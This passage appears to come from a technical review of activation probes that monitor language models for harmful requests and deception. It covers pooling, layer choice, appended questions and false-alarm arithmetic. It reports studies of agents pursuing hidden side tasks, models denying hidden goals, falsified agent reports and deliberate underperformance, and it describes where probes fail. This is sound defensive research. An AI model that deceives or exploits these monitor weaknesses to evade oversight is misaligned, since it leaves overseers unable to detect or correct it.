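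Training a probe to score every token is awkward because the labels describe whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues average the logits over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$, then weight each token's loss by

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}}}.$$

A token with $\bar z_t=3$ counts about 1,100 times as much as one with $\bar z_t=-4$, so the probe can give a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange without penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting puts nearly all the loss on the most suspicious tokens, which discourages false alarms.

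| | Google's probe, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Anthropic's probe, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Requests for help with cyberattacks | Exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Layers | One, halfway up | All |
| Tokens | Every token of the input | Every token, as the model writes |
| How token scores combine | Highest ten-token average | Running average |
| Traffic sent to a second model | About 8%, in tests | About 5.5% |
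| False alarms | 0.7% of short ordinary prompts (probe alone) | At most 0.05% of live traffic (whole system) |
| Missed cases | 8.6% of short harmful prompts (probe alone) | One serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts by hired attackers |

Google's figures come from test sets. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini, but those probes may use different settings. Anthropic's traffic figures come from a month-long trial in which the system scored real exchanges.

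Both probes add almost no computation because they read states the model has already computed. Google's costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as using Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the same prompts. Flash missed the same share of short harmful prompts as the probe and wrongly flagged fewer ordinary ones (0.3%), but it flagged 14.1% of harmless security questions, compared with 6.7% for the probe. Combining the two gave a lower weighted error than either alone, though the error bars are wide. Anthropic's whole system uses about a fortieth as much computation as a Haiku-sized classifier that reads every exchange.

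The choice between probing one layer and probing all of them depends partly on engineering. Kramár and colleagues at Google store one layer's states on disk, so they can try new probe designs quickly. Storing every layer's states would multiply the disk space by the number of layers. Cunningham and colleagues found that using fewer layers always made their probe worse. The Google team didn't test an all-layer probe, so the two papers don't show how much performance Google gives up by using one layer.

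### Combining scores from many tokens

The rule for combining token scores, called pooling, can matter more than the layer the monitor reads. Suppose a prompt of 900,000 tokens contains a harmful request of 100 tokens, and each token in the request scores 5 while every other token scores −1. The average over the whole prompt is −0.9993, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request, but the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens is 5.

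Kramár and colleagues saw this dilution in prompts close to a million tokens long, after training their probes only on short ones.

| Pooling | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Single highest token, for each set of weights | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% |

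Taking the maximum solves the dilution problem but gives a long prompt many more chances to trigger a false alarm. Averaging over ten tokens before taking the maximum removes isolated spikes. The learned average did work on long prompts when the team trained it on them, but that made training 22 times as expensive.

Reasoning traces are another case where a single token does badly. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) used states from the prompt and the written reasoning to predict whether the final response would be harmful. Its ICML 2026 abstract reported near-random results for the last token and the average, and an AUROC of up to 95% for the maximum. The revised paper, which covers seven models instead of four, no longer supports the claim that averaging is near random. Its results, averaged here over the seven models, also depend on the training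 data.

| Training examples | Last token | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses alone, in a fixed template | 53.3% | 84.4% | 87.8% |
| Existing examples in a fixed template | 70.5% | 93.1% | 92.1% |
| The same examples as ordinary chat messages | 78.7% | 92.4% | 94.0% |
| The model's own reasoning and responses | 85.5% | 95.4% | 96.0% |

The last-token probe gains 32 points between the top and bottom rows, far more than the others, so much of its weakness seems to come from training on tokens unlike those it later reads. Even with the best training data, it stays about ten points behind. Its score also changes by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1, so whether an alarm based on it goes off would depend heavily on which token the probe reads.

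Changing which tokens a probe averages can even reverse its result. A deception probe for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained on role-play, had an AUROC of 0.22 on deliberately poor exam answers when it averaged the whole response, and 0.58 when it averaged the last four tokens. Replacing each response with a fixed sentence that gave the same answer raised the whole-response AUROC to 0.43 and lowered the last-four-token AUROC to 0.39. The test covers only one model, and none of these scores is good enough for a usable detector. Still, a published AUROC for a deception probe is hard to interpret without knowing which tokens the probe averaged.

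*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared the last token, the plain average and a learned average for three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The best choice varied with the behaviour and the data. For detecting high-stakes conversations, Bajwa and Poesio left out the chat template's tokens, which diluted the average because they made up 53% of a training example and were the same in both classes.

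A probe can also learn which tokens and layers to use. The probes in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) first summarise the tokens within each layer and then combine the layers. These probes, which have up to 35 million parameters, did better than a method that reuses only the model's output logits and were competitive with much larger separate classifiers.

The price of this flexibility is labels. Wu and Wei fitted a formula for the error of an all-layer, every-token probe like Anthropic's, for a model with $N$ billion parameters and $D$ labels:

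$$E(N,D)=E(N)+\big(0.5-E(N)\big)\frac{B}{B+D\sqrt N}.$$

Here $E(N)$ is the lowest error the probe can reach. For true and false statements in the Qwen2.5 models, $E(N)=0.15\,N^{-0.22}$ and $B=3{,}400$. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the formula gives an error of 0.32 with 1,000 labels and 0.10 with 100,000. The formula was off by 0.03 on average. As with learned position weights, the all-layer probe beats the last-token probe only when there are many labels, so a team with a few hundred examples of a new kind of misuse should probably start with one layer and one position.

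### When to read

Because of the causal mask, the time of reading decides which evidence a monitor can use.

| Reading time | What the state can reflect | Earliest action | What the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | The whole request | Before the model writes anything | Whatever depends on the response, including the sampling routine's choices |
| First response tokens | The request and the opening | After a few tokens | Harm or error that enters later |
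| Every token | Everything written so far | Partway through the response | Little in the end, but some text may already be on the user's screen |
| After the answer | The whole exchange | Before display, if the system holds the answer back | The chance to stop an answer that the user has already read |

A monitor for harmful requests can wait until the end of the prompt to read the model's activations, and can pool over the prompt to guard against the rest of the text diluting the harmful part. Google's probe does this. It doesn't predict whether the model will refuse, so it also flags requests that would have done no harm because the model would have refused them.

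A monitor for harmful output needs to read every token. The first response tokens can give an earlier warning, but forecasts from them lost much of their accuracy on unfamiliar datasets. *TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports how quickly and accurately a detector that reads continuously can raise an alarm. On responses from InternLM3-8B, it caught 87.0% of the harmful ones and flagged 8.1% of the harmless ones, and the median first alarm came 17% of the way through. Kelp, a competing detector, raised its first alarm at 10.8%, with 82.4% caught and 6.7% flagged. In a 500-token response, an alarm at 17% comes after 85 tokens, which the user may already have seen unless the system delays the text slightly.

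Length is a problem here as well. Garg and colleagues give each token a small risk $q_i$ and accumulate it:

$$R_t=1-\prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-q_i).$$

If every token of a harmless response had a risk of 0.01%, the total risk would be about 10% after 1,000 tokens and would pass the 50% threshold after about 7,000. On one of the two test sets, most false alarms did come from the longest fifth of responses.

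A monitor can best judge whether an answer is wrong by reading at the words that state it or just after them, where some models collect information about their confidence. Earlier readings are less accurate. Chrabąszcz and colleagues' probes predicted errors on competition maths with an AUROC of only 66–76%. When the researchers used the whole sequence of probe scores instead of a single score, the first 5% of the reasoning was nearly as informative as all of it. This early signal may mostly reflect how hard the problem is, which could help a system decide which problems to retry but would be little help in detecting a mistake made halfway through. Predictions of harm, by contrast, kept improving as the reasoning went on.

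A false statement or a covert action can come anywhere in a response, so deception has no natural position for a monitor to read. Many recent monitors therefore create one.

### Appending a question

A monitor can add a question after the text and read the model's state at the end of the question. The question makes the monitored property relevant to the next token. The bare "assistant" marker that *Any-Depth Alignment* inserted into unsafe responses worked similarly.

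In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested activation probes at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o. They rewrote each conversation as plain text, appended a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?", and trained a probe on the last token's activations. The question improved detection most when training examples were few or came from a different kind of text than the test examples.

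The order of passage and question affects how many tokens the model has to process. Suppose a monitor checks a 2,000-token conversation for ten kinds of content, with a 30-token question for each. If each question also comes before the passage, the model has to process the passage ten times, or about 20,000 tokens. If the questions come only at the end, it processes the passage once and then the ten questions, or 2,300 tokens. If the software keeps the conversation in its original format, it can reuse the existing cache and process only the 300 question tokens.

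David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, use the cache in this way. They append an instruction after the user's turn, read the state at the instruction's last token, and then remove the instruction from the cache, so the response to the user is unchanged. They tested several instructions on kinds of attack absent from the probe's training data. The table shows the change in AUROC, in percentage points, compared with appending nothing.

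| Appended text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| "Read the message carefully" (paraphrased) | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify the input as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify the input as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

Asking for a classification helped even when the labels were meaningless. In Gemma, the instruction seems to make the model's states more similar across different kinds of attack, so a probe trained on some kinds transfers better to the rest. Naming the real categories helped somewhat more at a strict false-alarm rate. The instruction also helped probes that pool over many tokens, though the best wording varied from probe to probe.

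### Probes for deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published an influential set of deception probes in 2025. To train the best-known probe, they told Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to be honest or dishonest, gave it the same true statements in both cases, and fitted a linear probe on all but the last five tokens of each statement. They score a response by averaging the probe's scores across its tokens.

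von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, retested this probe and others on the same model while it played characters such as a flat-earther. At first, each true answer followed an ordinary prompt and each false one followed the character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. They then put both answers after the character's prompt.

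| Training data | Tokens read | AUROC, separate prompts | AUROC, same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | Response, at layer 22 of 80 | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| "Did you lie?" after an honest or dishonest answer | The "Yes" or "No" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| True and false statements in a chat | End-of-turn marker | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| The same, with more facts and orders to answer wrongly | End-of-turn marker | 0.980 | 0.976 |

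The last two probes read the same token, so the improvement comes from the training data. Most of the older probes had partly learned to detect disobedience. In one test, the model had to put its answer in square brackets. The right answer appeared in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, and all but one of the older probes mostly ranked the wrong answers above the right ones. The new probe scored perfectly, but von Klinski and colleagues designed its training data with this test in mind, so its result on the characters is better evidence.

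Asking "Did you lie?" therefore doesn't make up for poor training data, but the approach has worked much better with broader data. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups, using six layers between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. To monitor an agent, they append a question after every action, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They add the answer "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, score both, and take the difference. If the agent has misbehaved, "No" is the lie. Anything in the transcript that raises both scores equally cancels out.

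Their best probes detected hidden side tasks with an AUROC of 98.7% in one test environment and 98.0% in another, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the strongest text monitors that saw only the agent's actions. The second margin is small, and text monitors that also read the agent's reasoning might have outperformed both the probes and the action-only monitors. In the second environment, general questions produced too many false alarms in long runs, so the team asked specifically about "a hidden side task". Someone deploying a monitor would have to choose the question without knowing what kind of misbehaviour to expect.

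Another of their tests shows more clearly what internal states can add. In matching transcripts, two models each denied having a particular hidden goal, but one of them had it. A text monitor can't tell such cases apart, but the probe did with an AUROC of 99.5%, catching 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms.

Deception probes can also do poorly at a strict threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) runs transcripts of Gemini agents through GLM-4.7-Flash and applies a linear probe at layer 27. The probe ranked falsified reports above honest ones with an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the falsified reports at a false-positive rate of 2% and only 18.9% at 1%. Because it uses GLM's activations rather than Gemini's, it can detect only what GLM infers from the transcript.

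### A million exchanges a day

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 100 harmful exchanges and 999,900 harmless ones. If a monitor catches a share $r$ of the harmful ones and flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones, and $\pi$ is the share of traffic that is harmful, then the fraction of alarms that are correct is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

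The table assumes that a probe catches 80% of harmful exchanges at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 50% at 0.1%. A second model then checks the flagged exchanges. It confirms 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones.

| | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges flagged | 80 | 50 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | 9,999 | 1,000 |
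| Alarms that are correct | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Harmful exchanges left after the second check | 72 | 45 |
| Harmless exchanges left after the second check | 100 | 10 |
| Alarms that are correct after the second check | 42% | 82% |

On its own, the probe is wrong about more than nine in ten of the exchanges it flags, at either threshold. With the second check, the looser threshold becomes attractive because it catches 27 more harmful exchanges a day, with 90 more false alarms and about 9,000 more calls to the second model. Google and Anthropic go further and send 5–8% of traffic to a second model. Users notice the false-positive rate of the whole system rather than that of the probe. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful on Anthropic's service too, a refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 500 refusals per million exchanges, at least 400 of them mistaken.

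The second model's 1% error rate is optimistic, because the only harmless exchanges it receives are those the probe wrongly flagged, which are probably the hardest to classify. If it wrongly confirmed 10% of them, only 7% of the final alarms would be correct at the looser threshold. A second check helps most when its mistakes differ from the probe's. Cunningham and colleagues found that two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other more than their probe's scores agreed with a text classifier's, which helps explain why combining probe and classifier worked well.

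The unit used to report false positives also matters. *AgentDecept* measures them per turn. At a rate of 1% per turn, an honest agent would trigger at least one alarm in about 40% of its 50-turn runs, if the errors were independent.

### Testing a chosen position

The most revealing test of a probe is data from a source it wasn't trained on. One of Chrabąszcz and colleagues' probes for Gemma-4-12B had an AUROC of 86% on test data from its training source but 31% on another safety dataset, where it tended to rank harmless responses above harmful ones. David and Fomin build this test into their method by leaving out one whole dataset at a time. The threshold also needs to be checked on new data, because a threshold that gives 0.1% false alarms on one kind of traffic may give 2% on another.

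When a probe fails on new data, the cause may be the position it reads or the examples it was trained on. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes a simple check to tell which, training a fresh probe at the same position on half of the new data and testing it on the other half. If the fresh probe does well, the information is present at that position and the old training data caused the failure. If it also fails, another layer or token is worth trying.

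A probe should also beat a text-only classifier given exactly the text available at the probe's position. Wu and Wei made their matched pairs even stricter by tracking words that kept appearing on only one side and putting them on the other side in later pairs. For deception, researchers can hold the response constant. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the same kind of neutral reply came after both instructions to be honest and instructions to deceive. The replies contained no claim that could be a lie, yet probes still distinguished the two conditions. A probe that passes an ordinary lie-detection test may therefore be detecting the instruction rather than a lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* also recommends defining positions by their role in the chat template, because "third token from the end" can be a different token in another model.

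An intervention test of the probe's direction is useful when it compares that direction with a random push of the same size, in layers where the transformer design doesn't already guarantee an effect. Bajwa and Poesio found that the best layer for steering could be well before the best layer for detection. For deception and high-stakes conversations, the best directions for detection also weren't the best for steering. A failed intervention at the monitor's own layer is therefore a weak reason to reject the monitor. If the intervention has no effect at any layer, the probe may still be useful, but it could be relying on a correlation that disappears in new traffic, so the tests on unfamiliar data should count for more.
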